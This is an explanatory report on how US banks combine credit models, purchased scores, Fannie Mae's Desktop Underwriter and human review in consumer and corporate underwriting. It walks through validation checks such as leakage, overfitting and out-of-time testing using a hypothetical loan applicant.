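# Human review and back-testing in AI-assisted bank underwriting

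## From loan application to decision

Underwriting means deciding whether to lend to an applicant, how much, and on what terms. For consumer loans, large lenders leave most of that work to software. A statistical or machine-learning model, called a credit model, estimates how likely the applicant is to default. Lenders use this estimate alongside written rules from their credit policy, and staff decide the cases that the software leaves open. FinRegLab (2023), a US nonprofit research centre, reported that machine-learning models were already determining the outcome of applications from hundreds of thousands of consumers and small business owners every week.

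Banks check these decisions in two ways. A human underwriter can review an application before the bank pays out the loan. Later, once borrowers have had time to repay or fall behind, analysts can compare the model's predictions with what happened, a check bankers call back-testing. The errors each check can catch depend on when it takes place, so this section follows one application through the process.

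### One application, start to finish

A hypothetical applicant asks her bank for a $10,000 loan over three years, with no collateral. She earns $5,000 a month before tax, pays $1,400 in rent and $350 on a car loan, and owes $6,000 on a credit card with a $10,000 limit.

The bank first collects the applicant's income, job and housing costs from her application form, and her borrowing history from a credit bureau, a company that gathers repayment records from many lenders. These are the usual sources, according to *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. Most lenders also use a general credit score computed from the bureau data, often a score they buy from another company.

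Next the bank checks the applicant's identity and income. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which grew out of discussions with Citibank, Fifth Third, JPMorgan Chase and Synchrony, lists models used at this stage. Fraud models compare an application with known fraudulent patterns, and income models estimate earnings that the bank cannot verify directly. Some lenders also reject applicants with a recent bankruptcy or a bureau score below a set minimum before running their own credit model.

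Our applicant gets past all this, and the credit model estimates her probability of default, or PD, which is the chance that she will fail to repay as agreed within a stated period. A 4 percent chance of default within one year is much worse than a 4 percent chance within three. Lenders often use a score instead of the raw probability. FICO and VantageScore, the two general-purpose scores that US lenders use most, run from 300 to 850, with higher numbers for safer borrowers. A score ranks borrowers by risk, but the default rate at any given score changes with the economy, so borrowers with a 660 may default more often in a recession than in a good year. Suppose our applicant's PD is 4 percent, which corresponds to 660 on her bank's scale.

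The bank also applies policy rules alongside the model. These are fixed conditions in its credit policy, and a common one caps an applicant's debts relative to her income. Suppose this bank requires monthly debt payments, including housing, to stay under 45 percent of monthly income. At 12 percent interest, the new loan would cost the applicant about $332 a month. Credit reports do not always show the monthly payment on a card, so most banks estimate it, for example at 1.5 to 2.5 percent of the balance. At 2 percent, hers is $120. Her rent, car, card and new loan payments then total $2,202, or 44 percent of her income, and she passes. But some banks assume that a borrower will eventually use the whole card limit, which would raise her card payment to $200 and the total to 45.6 percent, and she would fail. The OCC sets no general maximum for such ratios and does not require a particular way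 of measuring them, though certain mortgages have their own federal rules. People at the bank therefore have to choose both the cap and how to count unused credit.

Finally, the bank compares her score with its cut-offs, the scores or PDs at which the automatic outcome changes. In FinRegLab's illustration, a lender automatically approves applicants who score 700 or more and refuses those below 600, while those in between may need further analysis. If a human underwriter does that analysis, the range from 600 to 699 is the referral band, which includes our applicant's score of 660.

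Real systems often use more categories than this. The OCC describes four results: automatic approval, automatic refusal, recommended approval and recommended refusal. Recommendations generally go to a member of staff. Most decisions on unsecured loans are fully automatic because they depend on past credit performance and some income and loan-size standards. Secured loans usually get some manual review, since there is a car or a house to value. Many bank managers prefer to keep the share of manual decisions small to save money and time.

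An override is a human decision that differs from the outcome the model and policy rules would have given. If the bank set up the band so that our applicant's file reaches the underwriter with a recommended refusal, approving her is an override. If the band only means that a person decides, there is no automatic outcome to depart from, and her approval will not appear in a count of overrides.

If the bank approves the loan, it still has to set the amount and the price, and the score usually feeds into both. In an example from FinRegLab, a borrower with a score of 760 gets a mortgage at 6 percent and one with a score of 660 gets it at 6.7 percent, with the difference meant to cover expected losses. On a card, a high scorer might get a $10,000 limit and a low scorer $1,000. If the bank refuses the applicant, US law entitles her to an adverse action notice, which states the principal reasons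 or her right to request them. The bank will never observe how she would have repaid the loan.

Once the loan closes, it runs until she repays it or the bank sells it or gives up on collecting it. US supervisors expect banks to classify a consumer loan as substandard when it is 90 days past due. They expect banks to charge off an instalment loan like hers, or book it as a loss, at 120 days and credit card debt at 180 days. Loans secured on homes follow somewhat different rules. However her loan ends, her record becomes part of the evidence on whether 4 percent was a sensible figure.

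### What sort of model

People use "AI underwriting" for methods that have rather little in common. The oldest of those still in wide use is logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the applicant and converts the total into a probability:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n$$

Here *p* is the PD, each *x* is a fact such as the number of recent missed payments, and each *b* is a weight that developers estimate from past loans. Suppose one missed payment carries a weight of 0.7. That roughly doubles the odds of default, which raises a PD of 4 percent to about 7.7 percent and a PD of 20 percent to about 33 percent. Because the weight is the same for every applicant, the model is easy to interpret but somewhat crude.

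A gradient-boosted tree model consists of many small decision trees, each a chain of if-then questions, such as whether an applicant has been bankrupt recently and, if not, whether her debts are above a certain level. Training adds the trees one at a time, with each new tree concentrating on the errors that the earlier ones left, and the prediction is a weighted sum across all of them. Because the questions are chained, the effect of one fact can depend on another. FinRegLab's example is a missed payment on a card that the customer hardly uses, which may indicate much less risk than a missed payment on a card in frequent use. Developers can capture some of these interactions with logistic regression by building separate scorecards for different groups of customers, but they have to find the groups largely by hand, and most such schemes have fewer than a dozen. A machine-learning algorithm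 may try hundreds of variations. FinRegLab's framework is optimistic about the resulting gain in accuracy, as might be expected given that banks building such models helped to shape it. It also acknowledges that working out why a given applicant scored as she did requires extra tools or limits on the model's structure.

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, instead produces text from patterns in a very large body of writing. A loan officer could describe our applicant to one and ask whether to lend. The answer would be fluent but might differ on a second try, and any percentage in it would not come from a model fitted to the bank's own repayment records. FinRegLab reports that banks do not widely use generative AI (models that produce text or other content) for credit underwriting, because of concerns that they could not manage the risks effectively.

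Banks have also avoided online models, whose weights change as new data come in during use. They underwrite with offline models, which developers fit to a fixed set of past loans and which stay the same until staff replace them. Two identical applicants, one on Monday and one on Friday, therefore get the same PD. The model that a reviewer tests in March is still the one running in June, whereas an online model would have changed by then. The disadvantage is that an offline model fitted to calm economic years keeps reflecting those conditions after unemployment jumps, until somebody notices and updates it.

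### Why one check is not enough

A PD of 4 percent is almost impossible to judge from a single case. Our applicant could default or repay whether her true PD was 4 percent or 7, and an underwriter can't tell from her file which is right. Only back-testing, which compares predictions with outcomes across many loans, can reveal such an error. Of a thousand loans like hers, about 40 should default. If 70 do, either the model is off or conditions have changed since its developers built it.

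Back-testing has the opposite weakness, because it needs loans that have already had time to go wrong and its averages hide individual mistakes. It therefore cannot stop the bank from making a bad loan. If an applicant added an extra zero to her income, or the credit bureau confused her record with that of someone with the same name, a person reading the file may notice before the bank decides. A back-test a year or two later will include one more default or one fewer good customer, but it won't show the cause.

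The two checks also cover different loans. Underwriters mostly review referred applications, so if a fault pushes risky applicants' scores above 700, their applications bypass review. Adding underwriters to the referral band would not catch this fault. The OCC points out that in highly automated lending, even a minor error tends to affect many transactions.

### Three lines of defence

Banks divide responsibility for these checks among three "lines of defence". The first line is the business staff who build the model, use it and earn money from the loans. They are responsible for the risk the model creates. The second line is independent risk and compliance staff, who manage validation (a critical assessment of whether the model is sound and fit for its use) and monitor the model afterwards. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the first two lines did their jobs but normally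 does not rebuild or revalidate the model.

Independence matters because a lending unit with a growth target has reasons to like a model that approves more people. The OCC's examiners therefore ask whether the people who validate a model have no stake in its passing, and whether control staff have the authority to restrict its use. US regulators call this idea "effective challenge". *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued in April 2026, describes it as critical analysis by objective experts who have enough standing in the bank to get things changed.

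The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces a text from 2011. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. They also hold that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on the organisation chart, so a bank with three clearly separated lines of defence can still have a weak second line.

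Its definition of a model covers complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory, and excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules. So the guidance applies to the model that gave our applicant 4 percent, but not to the 45 percent cap on its own, even though the cap could have led to an equally final refusal. FinRegLab points out that a bank that tests its scoring model in isolation will miss how far other rules and human decisions limit or reverse the model's effect.

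### Corporate loans

Nearly everything so far depends on consumer loans being small, numerous and similar. Commercial loans vary more, and a single one can be large enough to hurt the bank. The OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026) describes levels of approval that rise with a loan's size and risk, from a single officer to joint sign-off to a credit committee, a group of senior staff who decide together. The board generally approves any commercial loan whose default would damage the bank's financial condition. Committees pool knowledge, but they are slow and can make it unclear who is accountable. The OCC does not recommend one arrangement over the others. Small business loans are more like consumer loans, and many banks automate them.

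Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), an article for lending lawyers, describes corporate lending tools that enter a company's accounts into a standard format, rate its risk and help draft the credit memo before the committee meets. Some of these tools use generative AI, which the April 2026 guidance expressly excludes from its scope, although banks remain responsible for controlling it. The article describes how such a tool could gradually come to influence lending decisions. A bank buys it to process financial statements, it begins to flag problems and draft memo language, risk ratings start to change with its output, and nobody adds it to the list of models that need validation. This is a lawyer's scenario rather than a survey finding, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It would be a problem in corporate lending because a bank with a few hundred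 large, dissimilar loans and only a handful of defaults has little to back-test, and so relies more on the committee's own reading of the file.

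## Combining purchased credit tools with the bank's own models

Even a bank with a large modelling team buys much of its evidence about applicants from other companies. Those companies built their tools for their own purposes, so a bank has to know what a tool predicts, and for which loans, before relying on it.

### What a bureau score adds

A bureau score summarizes a person's record with earlier debts. FinRegLab lists the usual factors: whether she has paid on time, how much of her available credit she uses, how long she has had accounts, what kinds of credit she has handled, and how much new credit she has sought recently. The list doesn't include her income or the loan she now wants, so our applicant would have the same score whether she asked for $1,000 or $10,000. The score draws on broader data than the bank has, because scoring companies use the records of millions of borrowers at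 many lenders, while the bank's own files cover only its customers.

About a quarter of US adults have little or no traditional credit history, according to FinRegLab, and about 12.5 percent of adults had too little in 2020 for the most common credit scoring models to produce a score. Two newer scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, draw on more data, including on-time rent payments and "trended" data, which show whether a balance has been rising or falling. Trended data can distinguish a borrower who has paid a card balance down from $9,000 to $6,000 from one who has run it up from $3,000 to $6,000, even though both now owe the same amount.

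Mortgage lending is now moving to these scores. In April 2026, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development adopted both for mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, according to *HUD, FHFA roll out plans for new credit scoring in mortgages* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). That month, Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, began accepting VantageScore 4.0 from a limited group of lenders. In September, Fannie Mae's letter *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026) opened the score to all of its lenders while still allowing them to use the older Classic FICO.

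The scores share a scale, but a bank has no reason to expect a 660 on one to carry the same default rate as a 660 on another. Fannie Mae scheduled the release of FICO 10T scores for loans it acquired between April 2013 and September 2025, which would let lenders compare the new scores with known repayments. Until a bank has made this kind of comparison, it cannot safely apply its old cut-off to a new score.

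### The mortgage agencies' underwriting systems

Fannie Mae and its competitor Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders, package them into securities and guarantee investors against default. Each offers lenders an automated underwriting system, Desktop Underwriter (DU) from Fannie Mae and Loan Product Advisor from Freddie Mac. A lender enters the application and credit data, and DU returns a recommendation. Lenders hope for "Approve/Eligible", which means that the risk is acceptable to Fannie Mae and the loan meets its conditions for purchase.

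About 1,200 lenders sold home loans to Fannie Mae in 2025, and Desktop Underwriter (DU) assessed a large majority of those loans, according to Fannie Mae's *2025 Form 10-K*, its annual report to US securities regulators. Most of the others went through another automated system, such as Loan Product Advisor. Fannie Mae also buys some loans that lenders underwrite by hand.

Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU) considers much that a bureau score omits, such as the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, the borrower's debts relative to income, and whether the borrower will live in the house. When Fannie Mae introduced DU in 1995, credit scores were its main measure of creditworthiness. According to *There's More to Mortgages than Credit Scores* (2026), Fannie Mae replaced them in 2000 with its own assessment, which it built from its own loans and calls a better predictor. A minimum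 score remained an entry requirement until November 15, 2025. Fannie Mae explains in *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* that it dropped the minimum because it did not help the company assess risk. The company expected a negligible effect on the number of approvals.

Lenders must still supply a credit score with each loan they sell. Fannie Mae uses the scores for pricing and disclosures to investors, and the January 2026 sheet also says they help establish a minimum threshold for mortgage lending. That threshold is hard to reconcile with the November change, unless it applies only to loans outside DU.

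A bank's policy rules can be stricter than DU. By value, 26 percent of the conventional home loans that Fannie Mae acquired in 2025 went to borrowers whose debt payments exceeded 45 percent of income, the cap at our applicant's bank. A mortgage lender with that cap would have rejected all of those borrowers, whatever DU recommended.

### What an approval leaves open

An Approve/Eligible result is only as reliable as the data the lender entered. Fannie Mae samples loans for review but does not verify everything. It relies on "representations and warranties", the lender's binding promises that the information is accurate and that the loan meets the rules. If Fannie Mae later finds that a loan did not meet the rules, the lender may have to buy it back or cover the loss.

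So a lender that sells a loan to Fannie Mae passes on the credit risk but keeps the risk that it misdescribed the borrower. If the lender described her correctly and she loses her job, Fannie Mae bears the credit loss, except for any share it has passed on to insurers or investors. If a loan officer added a zero to her income, DU may well have approved the loan based on the false figure, and the lender may have to buy the loan back.

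By the end of 2025, Fannie Mae had asked lenders to repurchase only 0.45 percent, or roughly $1.5 billion, of the $329.3 billion of loans they delivered between May 2024 and April 2025. Lenders can also shed most of the risk over time, because they get relief from certain underwriting promises once a borrower has made 36 consecutive monthly payments with minimal delinquencies, or once the loan passes a full file review. By the end of 2025, 81 percent of the outstanding loans under this framework had relief on one of those grounds, though promises about compliance with the law never lapse.

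A lender can also obtain relief more quickly for income, asset and employment data that it validates through DU, which compares the application with outside records, and for house values that receive a qualifying risk score in Fannie Mae's appraisal tool. This gives lenders a reason to prefer an automated check to a person reading payslips, regardless of which is more accurate, because the lender remains responsible for the person's mistakes.

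DU's standards also change, so a loan approved in May might not be approved in July. Fannie Mae changed DU's minimum credit risk standards for new applications from June 27, 2026, and expected a "moderate reduction" in Approve/Eligible results (*Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.1 June Update*, 2026). A bank that uses DU as its credit policy adopts such changes without having decided on them. DU's result may still be informative, but a bank that intends to keep the mortgage bears the default risk and needs its own view of whether the loan is worth making.

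### Has Fannie Mae added machine learning to DU?

WTOP's *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem*, a news article on AI in mortgages, reports that Fannie Mae added machine-learning models to DU in January 2026. Fannie Mae's documents do not confirm this. The January release described in its *DU for Government Loans Integration Impact Memo* (2026) supports changes to federally insured and guaranteed loans. Fannie Mae announced a larger update, version 12.1, on January 28 and scheduled it for March. The changes listed in *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.1* (2026) involve areas such as accessory dwelling units, renovation loans and manufactured homes.

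In its annual report, Fannie Mae describes DU's risk models as its own and says it regularly reviews and recalibrates them. The description does not mention machine learning. WTOP could still be right, because a company can change the method inside a proprietary model without announcing it. But the January date is unconfirmed, and a lender should not tell its examiners that it is confirmed based only on a news story.

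### Why banks are moving to machine learning

A bank's own model can include factors that bureau scores and DU weren't designed to account for, such as the terms of a three-year personal loan or how customers with similar finances repaid the bank. The model's developers have to choose how flexible it should be.

Besides the missed payment on a rarely used card, FinRegLab gives two examples of relationships that trouble a simple logistic regression.

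Default risk may rise gradually with a borrower's debt-to-income ratio up to some level and then much faster. A logistic regression with a single weight for the ratio can't capture that change. If the weight multiplies the odds of default by 1.2 for every ten percentage points, the odds rise by the same factor from 20 to 30 percent as from 45 to 55. A decision tree can split borrowers at 45 percent and treat the two groups differently.

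The other example is a relationship that changes direction. People who use a moderate share of their available credit may be safer than both people who almost never use credit and people close to their limits. If the default rates are 3 percent for moderate users, 5 percent for rare users and 15 percent for those near their limits, a model with a single positive weight on credit use will wrongly rate the rare users safest. A negative weight would be worse, because it would rate those near their limits safest. Trees can fit this pattern because they can split the range in two places.

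Skilled developers can capture some of this in a regression by dividing credit use into bands or adding new variables by hand. Banks also use policy rules to cover gaps in their models. The 45 percent cap is in effect a crude threshold, which our applicant would fail if the bank counted her card differently. If the model handled the threshold instead, it might raise her PD from 4 percent to 6, and the bank might still approve her. FinRegLab suggests that machine learning may let banks simplify their rules in this way. The threshold would then also be subject to model validation, which doesn't always cover simple rules.

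The reasons banks might gain accuracy are clearer than the size of the gain. FinRegLab says that machine learning often predicts better than manual methods, and that banks generally propose a more complex model only where it outperforms the simpler one. Banks disagree about how large the improvement must be. Some require developers to build a traditional model alongside the new one, so that reviewers can see how much the extra complexity improves predictions.

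Companies tend to publish approval rates. In MortgagePoint's *Malloy Evans on Fannie Mae’s Single‑Family Strategy* (2025), Evans, a Fannie Mae executive, said that Desktop Underwriter (DU) approvals had risen by more than three percentage points since version 12.0, and credited better assessment of the factors behind missed payments. Zest AI, which sells underwriting models, claimed in a 2024 press release that it had helped lenders raise approvals by 49 percent for Latino applicants and 41 percent for Black applicants while holding risk constant, according to WTOP.

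The companies reported both figures themselves, and neither measures predictive accuracy. Any lender can approve more people by lowering its cut-off, so a rise in approvals counts as a gain only if defaults among the people approved don't rise with it. Policy changes also affect approvals, as with Fannie Mae's June 2026 change, which it expected to reduce them. A useful comparison would run the old and new models on the same later loans and report either the defaults at equal approvals or the approvals at equal defaults.

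### From a PD to a referral band

A PD does not settle whether a loan is worth making. That depends on what the bank earns if the borrower repays and what it loses if she doesn't. Our applicant would pay about $1,950 in interest over three years. Suppose that funding and running costs leave the bank $800, and that a default costs it $6,000 on average after whatever it recovers. With *p* as the PD over the life of the loan, the expected profit is

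$$(1-p)\times 800 - p\times 6000 = 800 - 6800p$$

This is zero when *p* is 800/6,800, or about 11.8 percent. At her PD of 4 percent, assumed here to cover all three years, the bank expects to make $528. At a PD of 15 percent, it expects to lose $220. The break-even PD depends on the assumptions, and would fall to 9.1 percent if a repaid loan earned only $600. A bank that wants a return on its capital would also set its cutoff somewhat below the break-even PD.

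The calculation requires a probability, so the bank first has to work out from its own repayment records how often borrowers with a score of 660 default on this kind of loan. It can then compare that rate with 11.8 percent. FinRegLab reports that some banks periodically give their risk staff updated tables relating scores to the odds of default.

The same arithmetic can set a referral band. A review is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. Suppose an underwriter costs $40 per file and her findings are equally likely to raise or lower the PD by half. Her review would move an applicant's PD from 10 percent to either 5 or 15 percent. The bank would approve at 5 percent, expecting to earn $460, and refuse at 15 percent, earning nothing. That averages $230, or $190 after paying for the review, compared with $120 for approving without one.

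| Model's PD | Expected profit without review | Expected profit with review | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $528 | $488 | −$40 |
| 8% | $256 | $224 | −$32 |
| 10% | $120 | $190 | $70 |
| 12% | $0 (refused) | $156 | $156 |
| 20% | $0 (refused) | $20 | $20 |
| 25% | $0 (refused) | −$40 | −$40 |

On these assumptions, review saves more than it costs for PDs between about 8.6 and 21.2 percent, which is the referral band. The band extends further above the break-even point than below it because the same percentage change in PD amounts to more percentage points when the PD is higher.

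The width of the band depends heavily on how much the underwriter can find out. If her review raised or lowered the PD by only a fifth, the band would shrink to between 10.8 and 13.2 percent. If it changed the PD by less than a tenth, the band would disappear, and the bank would do better to let the software decide every case. A later section examines the evidence on whether real underwriters add that much information.

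Our applicant's PD of 4 percent is outside all of these bands, although her bank refers everyone with a score from 600 to 699. Refusing her would make sense only if a reviewer found something that nearly tripled her PD, such as an invented employer. The toy calculation leaves out such rare discoveries, which are probably the best argument for reviewing some files to which the model assigns a low risk. But a targeted fraud check might find them at lower cost than a general referral band.

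### Input, floor or benchmark

A bank can use a purchased score as an input to its own model, which is an easy way to benefit from the scoring company's broader data. But the score already reflects the missed payments and card balances that the bank probably enters separately. FinRegLab notes that developers of traditional models try to avoid closely related inputs, which make it hard to tell how much each one contributes. Overlap is less of a problem for tree models, because they can use similar inputs for different purposes in different branches. With either kind of model, the bank depends on an outside product, and switching from Classic FICO to VantageScore 4.0 would change the meaning of an input even if the bank's code stayed the same.

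A score can also serve as a floor, below which the bank refuses applicants before running its own model. This costs little and is easy to explain. However, the bank may refuse applicants whom its own model would have approved, and because it never lends to them, it can't find out whether they would have repaid. DU had such a floor until November 2025. If Fannie Mae was right to forecast that removing it would have a negligible effect, the floor had excluded few people whom DU would have approved. A bank can check whether its own floor is similarly redundant by running its model on the applicants the floor excludes and counting the approvals.

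A bank can use a purchased credit score as a benchmark for its own model without using the score in any lending decision. It ranks the same past borrowers by the score and by its model, then checks which ranking put more of the eventual defaulters near the bottom. Financial companies of all sizes use FICO and VantageScore for benchmarking, according to FinRegLab. The comparison is a sensible minimum test, because a bank whose model can't beat a score that all its competitors can buy should probably just buy the score.

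### Second-look models

Some banks keep their traditional model and add a more advanced one that assesses only the applicants the traditional model has refused. FinRegLab calls this a second-look model. It can turn a refusal into an approval but never the reverse, so complaints are less likely, and a bank can try out machine learning or new data with little risk that the new model will wrongly refuse someone.

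Under this design, the bank does not run the better model on applicants the traditional model has approved, so it misses some bad loans. Suppose the second look finds 200 refused applicants whose true PD is 8 percent. At $256 each, lending to them adds $51,200 in expected profit. Suppose also that the traditional model has approved 100 people whose true PD is 20 percent. At $560 each, the bank's expected loss on them is $56,000. The new model could have identified these applicants, and the approvals also hurt those who cannot manage the loans. Banks also generally do not use second-look models to improve their pricing, so a safe borrower whom the old model rates as risky but acceptable continues to pay too much.

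FinRegLab therefore advises banks to plan how they will monitor the second model and when they will consider giving it a larger role. A pilot that uses the model only to reconsider refused applicants produces no evidence on how it would treat everyone else. The bank could get some by also running the model on the other applications and recording what it would have decided, without acting on the results.

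Lenders also disagree about which reasons to give an applicant whom both models reject. Many give the traditional model's reasons because they think it made the negative decision. Others prefer the second model's reasons because those finally prevented the loan. Combining the two sets is technically possible, but so complicated that lenders rarely do it.

DU also has a feature that can only help the borrower. If a lender obtains 12 months of a borrower's bank-account data, DU can use the borrower's cash flow to improve its risk assessment, according to Fannie Mae's June 2026 release notes. Fannie Mae first limited this to borrowers without a credit score and later extended it to others. Bank-account data and machine learning are often introduced together, but a bank can adopt either one alone, for instance by adding cash-flow measures to an ordinary regression.

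### Models from vendors

Smaller banks often rely on vendors even for traditional models, because they lack the staff and data to build their own. Large banks buy tools in particular areas, such as fraud, where a vendor can see patterns across many institutions. Some banks also buy a finished machine-learning model to score their applicants.

The bank then has to learn enough about the model to defend its use. FinRegLab suggests asking where the data came from and whether the vendor may lawfully use them, which applicants the development sample covered, what facts the model uses and what type of model it is. The bank should also find out how the vendor tested the model, how it generates reasons for refusals, and how it will tell customers about updates. The sample is especially important because a model built on card borrowers across the country may rank a rural bank's car-loan applicants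 poorly, and the vendor's average results would not show this.

Some vendors routinely supply detailed reports on a model's structure and test results, while others disclose far less to protect their intellectual property. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies accept in their April 2026 guidance that a bank may not receive the code, data or method behind a product. They still describe it as sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, have it validated, and compare its predictions with outcomes. The bank can make that comparison without the code by asking the vendor to score the bank's past borrowers and checking which of them defaulted.

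If a vendor will not provide enough information, banks can look for it elsewhere, add controls, or choose a different supplier. They can also investigate a vendor jointly with other banks, within the limits of antitrust law. They cannot hand over responsibility, because the bank makes the lending decision and legal duties such as explaining a refusal fall on it as the lender. FinRegLab acknowledges that a bank often turns to a vendor because it lacks expertise, but then needs expertise to supervise the vendor.

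Mortgage lenders now have a firmer obligation than the agencies' guidance. Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) requires lenders that use these technologies on loans for Fannie Mae to have formal policies, oversight and controls over vendors. The requirements took effect on August 6, 2026, and extend to systems that vendors and subcontractors run, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae AI Governance Deadline Arrives Aug. 6* (2026). Freddie Mac had already introduced requirements on the same subject, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*.

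### What lenders say about their own tools

Lenders' public claims are mostly about speed. Rocket Mortgage, whose parent group supplied about 12 percent of Fannie Mae's single-family volume in 2025, announced its Rocket Logic system in 2024. WTOP describes it as using the company's own data and call transcripts to help close loans faster. Better, an online lender, says its system can reach a decision in as little as 45 seconds, with a median of two minutes and 24 seconds. The company also offers other institutions a product that uses ChatGPT to make the credit process conversational.

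The bankers WTOP interviewed describe narrower uses. Brian Grzebin of Univest Bank and Trust says his bank uses AI to help interpret complex tax returns, and that a person makes the decision. George Taylor, who heads residential mortgages at M&T Bank, sees room for AI to streamline the process but wants people to stay involved.

These accounts are all self-reported, and they cover different tasks, such as reading a tax return and estimating a probability of default. A decision time of 45 seconds does not show whether the decision was good. None of the accounts includes a default rate, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether a lender's model predicts repayment better than a score it could have bought.

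## Testing and approving a model before it is used

Suppose our applicant's bank wants to replace the logistic regression that scores its personal loans with a gradient-boosted tree model. Its developers have fitted the new model to loans from 2019 to 2021 and report that it is much better at identifying borrowers who later defaulted. Someone who did not build the model must now check this claim. The steps below follow the practice FinRegLab describes at large banks. That practice developed under guidance that US regulators replaced in April 2026. The figures in this example are hypothetical.

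### Rebuilding the model and questioning its data

A validator starts by trying to recreate the model from its data. For a logistic regression this is usually routine. Training a tree model often involves random choices, such as which loans to use for each tree, so two runs can produce different models unless the developers have recorded how they fixed those choices. Developers also tend to use open-source software that changes often, and even a security update can shift the results. If the developers' version gives our applicant a PD of 4 percent and the validator's gives her 4.6 percent, the cause may be a random choice or a software update, or a developer may have deleted a batch of awkward loans without recording it.

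The validator then looks at the target, the event the model predicts, which here is default at any time in the three-year term. In October 2026, only loans made before October 2023 have a full three years of repayment history. A one-year target would let the developers use loans made as late as autumn 2025, but it would miss defaults in the second and third years. If the bank then used a one-year PD in the profit calculation from the previous section, it would approve some loans that lose money.

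Loan data from 2019 to 2021 is awkward to train a model on because lenders let many US borrowers pause payments during the pandemic, so some people who would otherwise have defaulted look like good customers. The validator might ask the developers to drop loans from this period or give them less weight, or she might accept them and ask for closer monitoring after launch.

She checks whether the model's inputs cover the main causes of default, and which of those causes the bank handles elsewhere in its credit policy. For example, the bank refuses applicants whose debt payments exceed its 45 percent cap, so the model has almost no such borrowers to learn from. If the bank later removes the cap and relies on the model, the PDs for heavily indebted applicants will be close to guesswork.

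### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the training data include information that the bank would not have when deciding on a loan. For example, developers might count each past borrower's overdue accounts using credit reports from 2025 instead of the reports the bank saw when people applied. For someone who defaulted in 2023, the count would then include the bank's own loan. The model would look very accurate in testing because this input partly reveals who defaulted. It would not have that information for new applicants, who cannot be behind on a loan they do not have yet.

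Holding back some loans for testing does not reveal this error if the developers made it before they divided the data, because every sample then has the same flaw, including a sample of later loans. The reliable but tedious remedy is to check each input for the date on which the bank would have known it. Machine-learning models can use hundreds or thousands of inputs, so a result that looks too good is a useful hint about where to start checking.

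### Checking what the model has learned

Next, the validator checks whether the relationships in the model make economic sense. One common tool is a partial dependence plot. To make one, the analyst sets one input, say the number of recent missed payments, to zero for every loan and records the average PD, then does the same for one, two, three and so on. Suppose the average PD rises up to three missed payments and then falls, as if a fourth made borrowers safer. A likelier explanation is that the bank lent to very few people with four or more missed payments, and only when an underwriter had found something reassuring that the data do not record.

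Developers can prevent this by restricting the model so that more missed payments never lower the PD. A similar restriction would be a mistake for an input like credit use, where moderate users may be safer than people at either extreme, so the validator has to judge each case. The plots can also mislead by combining unrealistic values. If income is set to $1,000 a month for someone with a $40,000 card limit, the model's PD means little, because hardly any borrowers like that exist. Judging whether a curve is plausible is also a fairly weak test, because people can find an explanation for almost any curve.

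### Overfitting

A model is overfitted when it has learned chance patterns in its training data as if they were real. If 14 past borrowers each had a true PD of 4 percent, the chance that three or more of them would default is about 1.7 percent. But a flexible algorithm that searches a thousand such groups will, on average, find about 17 that by luck have a default rate above 20 percent.

One of those groups might be borrowers who use 58 to 62 percent of their card limit and pay less than $400 a month on a car. Our applicant uses 60 percent of hers and pays $350. A model that used the group's past default rate as its estimate would give her a PD of 21 percent, and the bank would refuse her because of a coincidence.

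Developers can reduce the risk of overfitting by using fewer inputs or shallower trees, or by penalising the model during training for reacting too strongly to unusual cases. They can also use cross-validation, in which they divide the training loans into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for testing. Every loan is then used for both training and testing, but this takes more computing.

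### Unseen loans and a simpler benchmark

The more direct check is to test the model on loans kept entirely out of the developers' training process. These can be a random hold-out from the same period as the training loans or an out-of-time sample from a later period. The validator can run the old regression on the same loans as a benchmark to see whether the tree model's extra complexity is worthwhile. The table shows the share of eventual defaulters that each model placed in the riskiest tenth of loans.

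| Loans | Logistic regression | Tree model |
|---|---|---|
| Training loans, 2019–2021 | 40% | 62% |
| Random hold-out, 2019–2021 | 39% | 47% |
| Out-of-time test, 2022 | 37% | 38% |

The developers based their claim of a large improvement on the first row. Much of that improvement was overfitting, which is why the tree model drops from 62 to 47 percent on people who were not in its training data. It still looks clearly better than the regression on that test, but on the loans from 2022 its lead is one percentage point. Few validators would accept a model that is harder to explain for a gain that small.

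The random hold-out missed this because it reflects the same circumstances as the training data. Suppose that in spring 2021 a comparison website sent the bank a stream of applicants whose incomes it had overstated because of a software fault. Many of them defaulted, and the tree model learned to give a higher PD to everyone who came through that site. The random hold-out contains other people from the same site in the same spring, so the higher PD looks accurate. By 2022 the site had fixed the fault, but the model was still giving higher PDs to its applicants, who were now ordinary borrowers. The bank will always use its model on people who apply after the training period, and only the out-of-time test checks it on such people.

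FinRegLab calls a test on later, unseen loans the "gold standard" for detecting overfitting. But the test requires holding back the most recent loans, which developers most want for training. A model that fails at this late stage is also often slow and expensive to fix. The test loans stay unseen only if developers don't use them to choose between versions of the model. A team that tries fifty versions on the 2022 loans and submits the best one has in effect trained on them. Developers therefore use a separate sample to choose between versions. Data scientists call this sample the validation set, but it is unrelated to validation in the bank's sense.

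Even a clean out-of-time test covers only the later period for which the bank has data. If there was no recession in 2022, good results on loans from that year are weak evidence of how the model will perform during a recession.

### Changing the inputs

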